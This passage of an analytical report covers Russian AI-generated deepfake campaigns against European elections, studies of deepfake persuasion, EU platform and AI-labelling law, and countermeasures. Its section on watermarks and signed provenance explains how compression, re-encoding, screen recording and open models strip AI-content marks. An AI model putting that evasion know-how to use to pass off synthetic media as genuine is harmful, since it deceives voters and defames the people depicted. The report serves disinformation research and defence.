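Laboratory studies fill a gap in the field evidence by making sure that people watch a video and then measuring its effect on them. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a 2025 review of this research, found eight studies in which deepfakes measurably affected beliefs. In two of them, people found misinformation more vivid and credible as a deepfake than as text or as text with a photograph. An Irish experiment presented invented but plausible stories about politicians such as Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald as video, audio or text. However, the deepfakes may have worked no better than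 plain text, according to PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments to test whether a deepfake still influences people who know it is fake. For the first two, they invented a local official called John Carter and filmed an actor playing him in a bar, admitting that he had taken a bribe. The footage was made to look secretly recorded. They then made a deepfake by swapping the actor's face for another man's. In a control version of the real video, slot machine noise drowned out the confession.

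Before watching, some participants received a warning either that deepfakes exist or that this video was one. Afterwards they rated Carter's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with "impossible to say" in the middle, and explained their answers. The second experiment, with 275 Americans, tested every combination.

| Video | Warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
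|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake | Deepfakes exist | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake | This video is a deepfake | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Real | None | 2.18 | 89.7% |
| Real | Deepfakes exist | 1.49 | 82.1% |
| Real | This video is a deepfake (untrue) | 1.29 | 65.8% |
| Confession inaudible | None | −0.29 | 10.4% |

The explicit warning helped a great deal, but almost half of the people who received it still relied on the fake confession, including people who agreed the video was fake. In the first experiment, with 175 participants, 75 people saw the deepfake after an explicit warning. Of these, 52 agreed that it was fake, but 28 of those 52 still used its content to conclude that Carter was guilty.

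The third experiment, with 223 people in Britain, used a video made entirely with generative AI, in which a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Of those given no warning, 87.5% judged her guilty because of the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned.

These numbers are hard to apply to an election because John Carter is fictional. Some participants may have decided that he was meant to be guilty within the story, and Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out such explanations. They also paid people to watch closely and excluded those who failed a question about where Carter had hidden the money, whereas people scrolling through X watch much less closely. On the other hand, the participants had no earlier opinion of Carter, and most voters in Saxony-Anhalt know similarly little about the candidates far down a party list.

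Michael Hameleers and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam used deepfakes of real politicians in an experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. They published it in March as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026). In the American deepfake, the Democrat Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

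*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that participants found the deepfakes much less believable than real speeches, yet thought worse of the politicians after watching them. The drop was largest among people who had liked the politician beforehand. A fact-check shown straight after the video made people more doubtful about it but didn't repair the politician's reputation. Most of the damage to the politicians had faded within the week. The videos didn't make anyone more sympathetic to the riot.

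That last finding suggests that an operation that publishes one deepfake in July would achieve little by September, but one that publishes several a week until polling day might sustain the damage. American participants who saw the deepfake twice did think worse of Pelosi than those who saw it once. But the researchers ran the experiment in 2021 with voice actors and somewhat flawed pictures, so it can't show what effect today's cloned voices would have.

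Matryoshka's typical video differs from all of these. A narrator says that Wegner killed someone, but the pictures don't show it and Wegner doesn't confess on screen. The experiments are more relevant to Storm-1516's staged witnesses and to deepfakes of politicians than to most of the videos HUR described.

### Persuasion by chatbots and AI-written text

Conversations with AI chatbots can measurably shift people's political opinions, but that doesn't show what a fake news report can do. A chatbot can answer a person's specific objections, and the person has chosen to keep talking. A fake news report lasts about a minute, gives everyone the same message and can't reply.

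Viewers may care less about the use of AI than about the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), researchers showed people written policy arguments and told some of them that AI was the author. About 95% of that group believed the label, and the arguments persuaded them as much as they persuaded people who weren't told this. The experiment used policy arguments rather than stories about invented crimes, so it doesn't show that people ignore a label that calls a story false.

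### Who won in Germany and Hungary

The AfD, which Matryoshka's operators never attacked, won a decisive lead in Saxony-Anhalt on 6 September, according to DW. That put it in a position to form Germany's first far-right state government since the Second World War. In Hungary, the operators supported Viktor Orbán by portraying him as the victim of plots, but he lost, and Péter Magyar's party won two-thirds of the seats.

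Crediting the operators with the AfD's result in Saxony-Anhalt would require knowing how the AfD would have done without them, and the most natural guess is about the same. The party had already finished second there in 2016 and 2021, and polls put it above 40% before the vote. German voters had their own reasons to be unhappy with the federal government, and nearly all of the fake posts were in English.

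Orbán's defeat in Hungary doesn't prove that the videos failed, either. He might have lost by more without them. The operators may also have had aims other than influencing who won. Many of their fakes attacked Ukrainians, and if these made Hungarians more hostile to Ukraine, that hostility would help Moscow even after Magyar's victory.

Russian videos were also a small part of the Hungarian campaign. Political Capital (2026), a Budapest research institute, wrote that government actors had never produced deepfakes on such a scale in any EU country. Orbán's side had money, a friendly press and a large Hungarian-speaking audience, and it still lost heavily. This suggests that AI videos can't rescue an unpopular government, though the effect of the videos can't be separated from that of everything else voters disliked.

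The defeats of Moscow's preferred side in Moldova and Armenia don't show that the videos had no effect. If Russian operators work hardest where their side is in trouble, their campaigns will coincide with defeats even if each video helps a little.

### How a small audience could still do harm

Some researchers and officials accept that Matryoshka reaches few people but still consider it dangerous. They give several arguments, some better supported by evidence than others.

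One fake may reach a politician or broadcaster whom millions of people follow, which would make up for hundreds of failures. This has happened with Storm-1516. Bloomberg counted more than 190 of its fabricated stories, and US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of them, Meduza reported in April 2026. The staged video of a man spoiling AfD ballots, one of the election-day false claims that DW checked, got 10,000 views in an X post from an account that promotes the American conspiracy theory QAnon. Many other accounts shared it in English and German.

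None of Matryoshka's 141 German election videos is known to have reached a wide audience in the same way. Part of the reason may be that a video from an account without followers has nobody to share it. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, a study of synthetic images on social media, also found that most deepfakes reached small audiences, while the rare, highly realistic ones drew more engagement than most other political categories. A low average across all the fakes can therefore hide one that draws wide attention.

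Domestic rumours also spread widely, and may do so more easily. The false claim that officials in Halle were counting postal votes too early used no AI and, as far as anyone knows, had no Russian help. It had over 160,000 views on X, 16 times as many as the post with the staged ballots.

The videos can also harm the people they depict, which view counts don't measure. A candidate falsely accused of murder suffers even if the other 100,000 viewers are bots, because the candidate has seen the video, and relatives and party colleagues may have too. There is little published evidence of this harm. Meyer and Smirnova counted 53 politicians whom the German videos defamed, but the only detailed account of how it felt comes from Eric Stehr, who was torn between amusement and helplessness. Nobody has reported that a candidate withdrew because of a fake. A short survey of the 53 would show whether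 others took it harder and whether any now hesitate to speak about Ukraine.

The fear that fakes make people doubt real footage has better support. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, people who saw the genuine confession after a general reminder that deepfakes exist rated Carter's guilt at 1.49, compared with 2.18 without the reminder. They gave the real evidence less weight, even though they weren't noticeably more likely to call the video fake. One of the studies in the 2025 review also found that deepfakes can reduce trust in news on social media.

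Some people may stop caring whether footage is real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of online reactions to real and suspected deepfakes in Sudan, sorted comments by how far the writers trusted what they saw. Besides "trusting" and "distrusting", it included a label for commenters who thought it irrelevant whether the footage was true.

None of this research measures how much Matryoshka contributed to any decline in trust in video. Europeans also see AI-generated cats, advertisements and World Cup fans, as well as warnings about deepfakes from governments and newspapers. If trust is falling, Russian operators are probably a minor cause, though they benefit from the decline.

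A politician can exploit the same doubt by calling a real recording fake. In one of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, falsely telling people that the genuine confession was a deepfake cut the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video from 89.7% to 65.8%. In the third experiment, the share fell only from 83.3% to 78.9% after the same lie, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A false denial can therefore persuade some viewers, but most people in both experiments still believed the video.

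Marquart, of the University of Copenhagen, and her co-authors tested such accusations in a panel experiment with 788 people. Those who heard that an authentic video was misinformation or disinformation found it less credible, and the effect lasted three days. Their opinions on the policy in the video didn't change. Participants found the accusation of deliberate disinformation less believable than that of misinformation. Politicians who blame Russia for an embarrassing recording might therefore do worse than those who call it inaccurate. The investigators of the German campaign reported no case of a politician escaping a real scandal this way.

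News coverage may give the operators influence that their videos don't. A headline about Russian clips with "200,000 views" gives readers the impression that the Kremlin can reach anyone, and some may then suspect that Russia is behind their neighbours' opinions or the election result.

People readily believe in that power, as an episode from October 2026 shows. After Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, a large Russian technology company, social media users reported that hostile accounts had vanished and their feeds had become friendlier. According to Facciani's *The Russian Bots Didn’t Disappear. So Why Did the Internet Feel Nicer?* (2026), President Zelensky said that it felt easier to breathe on social media after the strikes. Most of Yandex's automated traffic came from web crawlers, which index pages for a search engine and never post anything, so the reports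 were not confirmed by a chart from the internet company Cloudflare that showed this traffic falling almost to zero. *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, by the research company Graphika, examined claims that bots supporting the AfD, Donald Trump's movement and Reform UK had fallen silent, and it reported no notable decline.

The people who shared that story mostly opposed Russia, and they greatly overestimated its control over their feeds. This is good evidence that people exaggerate Russia's influence. It is much less certain that the exaggeration harms democracy, since nobody has shown that readers of such stories lose faith in elections or treat their opponents differently.

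### How to measure destabilization

HUR didn't define "destabilize". It might mean that fewer citizens trust the vote count, that East and West Germans dislike each other more, that political violence increases, or that a government can no longer hold to its policy on Ukraine. These outcomes can be measured separately, through polls on trust and hostility, police records of political crimes, and public parliamentary votes on aid. A campaign could succeed by one measure and have no effect on the others.

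Researchers can use the ARD poll on reunification as a baseline for feelings between East and West. If a repeat poll showed that western satisfaction had fallen from 64% to 50%, the cause could just as well be the economy or a dispute over pensions as the videos.

The invented claims offer a cleaner test, because almost nobody else spreads them. A pollster could ask Berliners whether they had heard that their mayor was suspected of killing a tennis player. Some people say they have heard claims they haven't, so the survey should also include a similar, unpublished claim that the researchers made up. If 4% remember the Russian story and 3% remember the researchers' own, only about 1% have probably come across the Russian one. Asking the same people a year later would show whether they still believed it.

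Finding out whether that 1% had lost trust in elections is much harder. For a simple comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share who trust the vote count, and d is the difference researchers want to detect. The two numbers in brackets are standard values that set the risk of a false alarm at 5% and the chance of finding a real difference at 80%. With p at 50% and d at one percentage point, each group needs 39,200 people. If only one German in a hundred has seen a fake, researchers would have to survey almost four million people at random to find 39,200 who have.

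Researchers can reduce that number. They could survey the same people before and after a campaign, or use platform records to find users who saw the posts. They would still have to account for differences between people who come across such videos and people who don't. Someone who follows accounts that share stories about stolen AfD ballots, for example, probably already distrusted the count.

An experiment would avoid this by showing the videos to a random half of the participants. But it would expose voters to Russian defamation of real candidates, so the researchers would have to wait until after the election or explain the deception immediately. It would also measure only how the videos affect people who watch them, not how the campaign affected a country where most people never saw one.

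## What governments, platforms and targets can do

Deleting the videos is the most direct response, but some platforms do it more readily than others. Bluesky and TikTok often remove Matryoshka's posts fairly quickly, according to DW. When Eric Stehr asked X to take down one of the fake videos about him, the company said it "saw no reason" to.

### Deleting posts and accounts

DW suggested that removals may be one reason the campaign has had limited impact, but it did not report how many posts the platforms deleted or how quickly. Maristany de las Casas wants platforms to suspend the accounts and make suspicious posts harder to find in search results.

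The bought views arrive within the first hour, so if a platform deletes a post the next day, the operators already have a view count to show whoever pays them. A late deletion can still stop a popular user from finding the fake video and sharing it, which is the most likely way for it to reach a large audience.

Deleting accounts does little if the operators can easily replace them. After X removed Operation Undercut's Moldovan accounts in September 2025, the operators had new ones within a day. X has also acted against Matryoshka at times, for example by deleting several posts about the Spanish election, so its answer to Stehr doesn't mean that it always refuses to act.

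When a platform removes a post, it also removes evidence. Journalists could examine many of the fakes only because Antibot4Navalny keeps an archive of them. Candidates should therefore save the video and note the account name and the time before reporting the post.

### What EU law requires of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act gives Stehr a right to complain, but it doesn't oblige X to delete everything false. Anyone can notify a platform of content they believe is illegal, and the platform must process the notice. National law determines what is illegal. Defamation is a crime in Germany, so an invented murder could be illegal, while a made-up survey about reunification might be lawful. The broadcaster whose logo appears in the video may have a simpler case under trademark or copyright law. Users who disagree with a platform's decision can appeal to the platform and then to an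 out-of-court dispute body.

The DSA places a wider duty on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X, TikTok and Facebook. They must assess the risks their services create for elections and public debate, including through disinformation, and take reasonable steps to reduce them. This duty can cover lawful content, but it concerns the platform's system as a whole, so a platform could meet it and still leave a particular fake online.

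The platforms write these risk assessments themselves. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok, its built-in AI chatbot. X also classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle asks what regulators can achieve against disinformation, where the law is much less clear, if they can't enforce the rules in a case about child abuse images.

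Enforcement is also slow. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024 and reached preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December 2026, which it announced in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Meta can now read the file and reply, and a board of national regulators will give its opinion before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. By comparison, Matryoshka's campaign against the German elections lasted about three months.

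As one remedy in the Meta case, the Commission wants the company to find out who is behind the advertisements it shows. The case is about fraud, but this would also make political deception harder. Storm-1516's advertisements about Hungarian conscription came from a Facebook page registered as a beauty salon, and a serious identity check might have caught that.

### The cases against X

The Commission has fined X once under the DSA, but not for leaving disinformation online.

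| Case | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Decision of December 2025 | Blue checkmarks, advertising archive, researchers' access to data | €120 million fine, which X is challenging in court |
| Rest of the proceedings opened in December 2023 | Illegal content, information manipulation, recommendation software | Unfinished in July 2026 |
| Investigation opened in January 2026 | Risks from Grok, including sexualised deepfakes | Undecided on 3 December 2026 |

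The fine was the first under the DSA. Regulators objected that X's blue checkmarks involved "deceptive design practices" and could expose users to manipulation, according to *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026). X has since changed the label on these accounts from "verified" to "premium", according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), an AFP report. When the Commission opened the Grok investigation, it also widened its older proceedings on X's recommendation software (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). The wider proceedings could matter for Matryoshka, whose operators may buy views partly to make the software recommend their posts.

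For now, the most useful result is better access to data. In July 2026 X promised to give eligible researchers free access to public data, process their applications faster and lift its contractual ban on their collecting the data automatically, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Researchers could use this access to count fakes more completely and study how the bought views arrive. However, the board of national regulators considered the plan insufficient, mainly because of weak auditing. X has until mid-January 2027 to carry out the plan, and the audit will follow, only a few months before France's presidential election.

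The dispute has also become diplomatic. In September the US Justice Department asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X's challenge to the fine, which the Commission said it was "ready to defend", according to BNN Bloomberg's *EU says ‘ready to defend’ X fine* (2026). If the Commission loses, it will probably be more cautious about the harder questions in the unfinished proceedings.

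These cases cannot reach some of the relevant services and countries. Vlahčević Lisinski identifies Telegram, American platforms that escape European law, and the EU candidate countries in the Western Balkans as weak points. Viginum found in 2024 that some of Matryoshka's fakes had appeared on Telegram before they reached X.

### Labels for AI content

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. The duty applies to "deployers", those who use an AI system for more than purely personal purposes. "Providers", who supply the systems, must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. National market surveillance authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*.

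The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed other parts of the AI Act in July but left this date unchanged, according to the law firm Cobalt. Another law firm, Reed Smith, says that systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and that deepfakes made before 2 August don't have to be labelled. Matryoshka's first videos about the German elections therefore needed no label. The clip with Sarah Jessica Parker's cloned voice almost certainly needed one, because it appeared on 1 September.

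EU transparency rules for AI can apply to people who make the videos in Russia. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) extend the duty to deployers outside the EU who expect their content to reach people inside it, including by posting deepfakes on the open internet. The duty covers a firm that makes the videos for money but exempts private hobbyists. The Kremlin office that ordered the videos might not be covered, because the Commission doesn't treat a client as a deployer if the client leaves decisions about AI to its agency.

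Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. A regulator would have to identify the operators and then collect the money in Russia. Complying would also defeat the operators' purpose, because a fake Der Spiegel report with a notice that its voice is synthetic would no longer pass as genuine.

If about six in ten of the German videos have no AI voice, most would remain unlabelled even if everyone complied with the AI Act. The video of a man in white gloves crossing out AfD votes needed no AI, so the Act doesn't apply to it. The Act covers an anonymous synthetic narrator less clearly than an imitation of Parker's voice, because it defines deepfakes as content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events.

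Hosting someone else's deepfake doesn't make a platform a deployer under the EU's AI Act. The Act only encourages platforms to preserve labels, although the Digital Services Act may require more of them. In 2025 the Polish Institute of International Affairs noted that Meta's labels for AI content relied mainly on users to declare it, which doesn't work against people who want to deceive.

The disclosure duty is more useful against people and organizations that regulators can identify and that have money in the EU. A regulator can locate and fine a political party that publishes a deepfake of its rival without disclosing it. The same might be true of some businesses behind YouTube channels with invented experts.

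### Watermarks and signed files

A watermark is a pattern that the provider's software hides in a picture or recording. In speech, for example, the software can change the loudness of certain frequencies by too little for anyone to hear. A detector then checks for that pattern. This is more reliable than looking for general signs of AI, because the provider chose the pattern the detector looks for.

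Recompressing a video can weaken its watermark. Editing programs compress a video when they export it, and platforms usually compress it again after the upload. Compression saves space by removing detail that people don't notice, which is where the watermark is hidden.

Suppose the software hides 1,000 small changes in a voice recording. In an unmarked recording, about 500 of the 1,000 places will match the pattern by chance, give or take 16. In a fresh marked file, perhaps 900 match, so there is no doubt. If compression and background music scramble nine-tenths of the marks, the expected number of matches is

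0.1 × 900 + 0.9 × 500 = 540.

About six in every thousand unmarked recordings would score that high by chance. A platform that checks millions of uploads can't accept so many false alarms, so it has to set a higher threshold, which the fake doesn't reach.

Engineers can design audio watermarks that survive ordinary compression, but a determined forger can still try to defeat them by changing the speed, adding noise or playing the voice through a loudspeaker and recording it again. In its guidelines, the European Commission says watermarks should withstand common alterations and deliberate attacks, but only as far as current technology allows.

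To create a provenance record, the software that makes a file attaches information about its origin and calculates a short code from the content. Altering the content changes the code. The software signs the code with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Digitally signed information of this kind is one of several layers in a voluntary EU code of practice, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). The European Commission published the final code of practice on 10 June, according to its announcement, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

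A video's signed record is hard to forge, but it is easily lost when someone records the screen or re-encodes the file with a program that doesn't copy the record. The new file then looks like the millions of videos that never had one.

Open models make evasion even easier, because an operator can download one, run it on a private computer and delete the step that adds the watermark. The AI Act's marking duty covers complete open-source systems, but the European Commission does not apply it to suppliers of components, such as a model that someone else has to build into a system. Whoever builds the system is responsible for marking its output, and someone working for Matryoshka won't do it.

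Signatures could be more useful on genuine news. If Der Spiegel signed all its videos and X displayed the signature, viewers would have a reason to distrust an unsigned video attributed to the magazine, whether or not the forger had used AI. This would require nearly every outlet to sign its videos and every platform to preserve the signatures. Until then, viewers can use a simpler check recommended by DW and look for the video on the outlet's official account. DW also advises them to ask whether the footage supports the story.

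### Warning people in advance

Maristany de las Casas argues that Matryoshka's rigid routine lets monitors prepare for it. A small newsroom or election office that watched only between 15:00 and 19:00 on weekdays (12% of the week) could have caught about three-fifths of the German posts as they appeared.

Because the same stories are recycled, monitors can prepare for accusations of sexual abuse, corruption and vote-rigging, though they can't predict which story will catch on. An election office could explain before the vote what a real postal ballot looks like, including the hole in the corner for blind voters. Researchers call this "prebunking". Officials then don't have to explain the ballot for the first time when a fake is already circulating.

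The operators can read the same studies and start working on Sundays, but so far they apparently haven't, since they kept their weekday routine after researchers described it.

Maristany de las Casas also wants more money and training for local authorities, civil society groups and media, because most resources for this work are at the federal level. He recommends agreed procedures for sharing information between these groups and the police. This seems sensible for state elections, where a local reporter is more likely than an analyst in Berlin to know which party a candidate belongs to.

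The BfV warned the German public on 12 August, seven weeks after the first posts and 25 days before Saxony-Anhalt voted. It described the videos' format, which could help people recognize them. An earlier warning would have reached more people before they saw a fake, but the agency would have had less evidence.

French authorities also warn candidates directly. Gabriel Attal's lawyers said that Viginum and the defence and security secretariat had told him about campaigns against him, according to The Insider. A private warning gives a candidate time to save evidence and prepare staff without publicizing the story. Nobody has measured whether warned candidates suffer less damage.

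### Complaints, sanctions and the Democracy Shield

Attal filed his first criminal complaint on 5 August, the day after The Insider reported on the fake videos about him. Complaints let investigators demand account records and payment details that fact-checkers can't obtain. An investigation that leads to a suspect in Russia will probably go no further, because Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, but accomplices, server companies and account sellers inside the EU are easier to reach. A complaint also creates an official record of a possible crime.

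EU sanctions freeze assets, ban travel and forbid Europeans to do business with the people and firms on the list. They have less effect on a Moscow contractor paid by the Russian state than on someone who needs a European bank or web host. Sanctions may have made the Doppelganger operation more expensive, but it was still running a year after the EU sanctioned its organisers.

The European Democracy Shield is the EU's attempt to connect this work. The Commission presented it in November 2025 as a policy programme, so it gives officials no new power to delete videos. It provides for a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU bodies and governments can share information, a network of fact-checkers, and a procedure for handling major incidents under the DSA. The Shield had little visible role in the response to the German campaign. DW and ISD didn't mention it when they described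 what platforms, police and researchers did.

Vlahčević Lisinski thinks regulation matters less than independent media, fact-checking, media literacy and persuasive democratic communication, and she points to Hungary's 2026 election. Hungarian fact-checkers exposed several smear campaigns before Viktor Orbán lost. But voters had many other reasons to reject him after sixteen years in power, so one election can't show how much the fact-checkers contributed.

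### The free-speech objection

Donald Trump described the fine against X as censorship. A few weeks later, his State Department announced sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton, BSS reported. The Commission's spokesman answered in September that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens, according to Cook and Chan. That answer doesn't address whether the law restricts speech too much.

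Trump's description doesn't fit this fine, which was about checkmarks, advertising records and data access rather than deleting opinions. His objection is stronger against the duty to reduce risks to "civic discourse", because the term is vague and a company that could be fined 6% of its turnover may delete lawful criticism of aid to Ukraine to be safe.

Official warnings can also seem partisan. The BfV answers to the federal interior ministry, and Matryoshka mostly attacked the governing parties and their centrist rivals. When the BfV tells voters before an election that smears target parties whose positions don't suit Russia, supporters of the AfD and the BSW may reasonably take this as advice to vote for someone else.

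The best response is to act against the deception without restricting the opinion. A platform can establish that Eurostat never made a video about dividing Germany without judging whether the division is a good idea. It can suspend accounts for impersonation or bought views, and any German can still make the same argument under their own name. Users whose posts a platform removes by mistake can appeal under the DSA. Agencies can likewise limit a warning to the forged logos, the false claims and the evidence for a foreign origin.

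An anonymous user who shares a fake video believing it is real hasn't impersonated anyone, so deleting that post is harder to justify than deleting the original. Adding a note that the broadcaster didn't make the video would restrict speech less.

### Whether to publicise a fake

Exposing an operation has clear benefits. Fact-checkers in south-eastern Europe stopped wasting time on Matryoshka's emails once they knew the pattern. Maristany de las Casas believes public exposure can help people resist the operation's tactics, and formal attribution, as with Storm-1516, helps a country agree on what it is facing.

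He also acknowledges that publicity can help the operators. In 2024, CORRECTIV received a request to spread its debunking widely, which suggests that the operators want publicity. Experiments with deepfakes suggest that a correction doesn't undo all the harm, and that general warnings can make people trust genuine footage less.

Whether a news article debunking a fake does more good than harm depends largely on how far the fake has already spread. Suppose 1,000 real people would see the fake and 500,000 would read a newspaper article about it. If the article stops half of the 1,000 from believing the fake, it helps 500 people. If one in 500 of its readers later remembers the accusation but forgets that it was false, it misleads 1,000. For a fake that would reach 200,000 people, the same article would help 100,000 and still mislead only 1,000. These proportions are guesses, although an explicit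 warning cut reliance on a fake confession by nearly half in Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment.

By this reasoning, newsrooms should usually ignore a Matryoshka video that only bots have watched, and respond quickly when a well-known politician shares one. Maristany de las Casas thinks monitors can reasonably either expose content when it shows signs of spreading or publish the operation's weaknesses. Publishing the weaknesses lets journalists describe the English captions, the wrong party names and the bought views without repeating the claim that a candidate killed someone. No one has tested either approach on voters during one of these campaigns.

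HUR's statement of 19 November largely avoided the risk of spreading individual fakes. The text InternetUA reproduced contains no video, no link and no accusation against a named politician. It repeated the call to divide Germany, but that call was already well known. Its warning about copied logos could make some readers more careful.

HUR was less careful to avoid boosting the operators' reputation. It wrote that AI videos were appearing en masse but didn't mention that few real people seem to watch them. A Moscow contractor could quote that statement to a client as evidence of success. HUR also didn't tell readers how to check a video. In another warning, it could name the operation, include the evidence of fake views and advise readers to look for the report on the broadcaster's own account.
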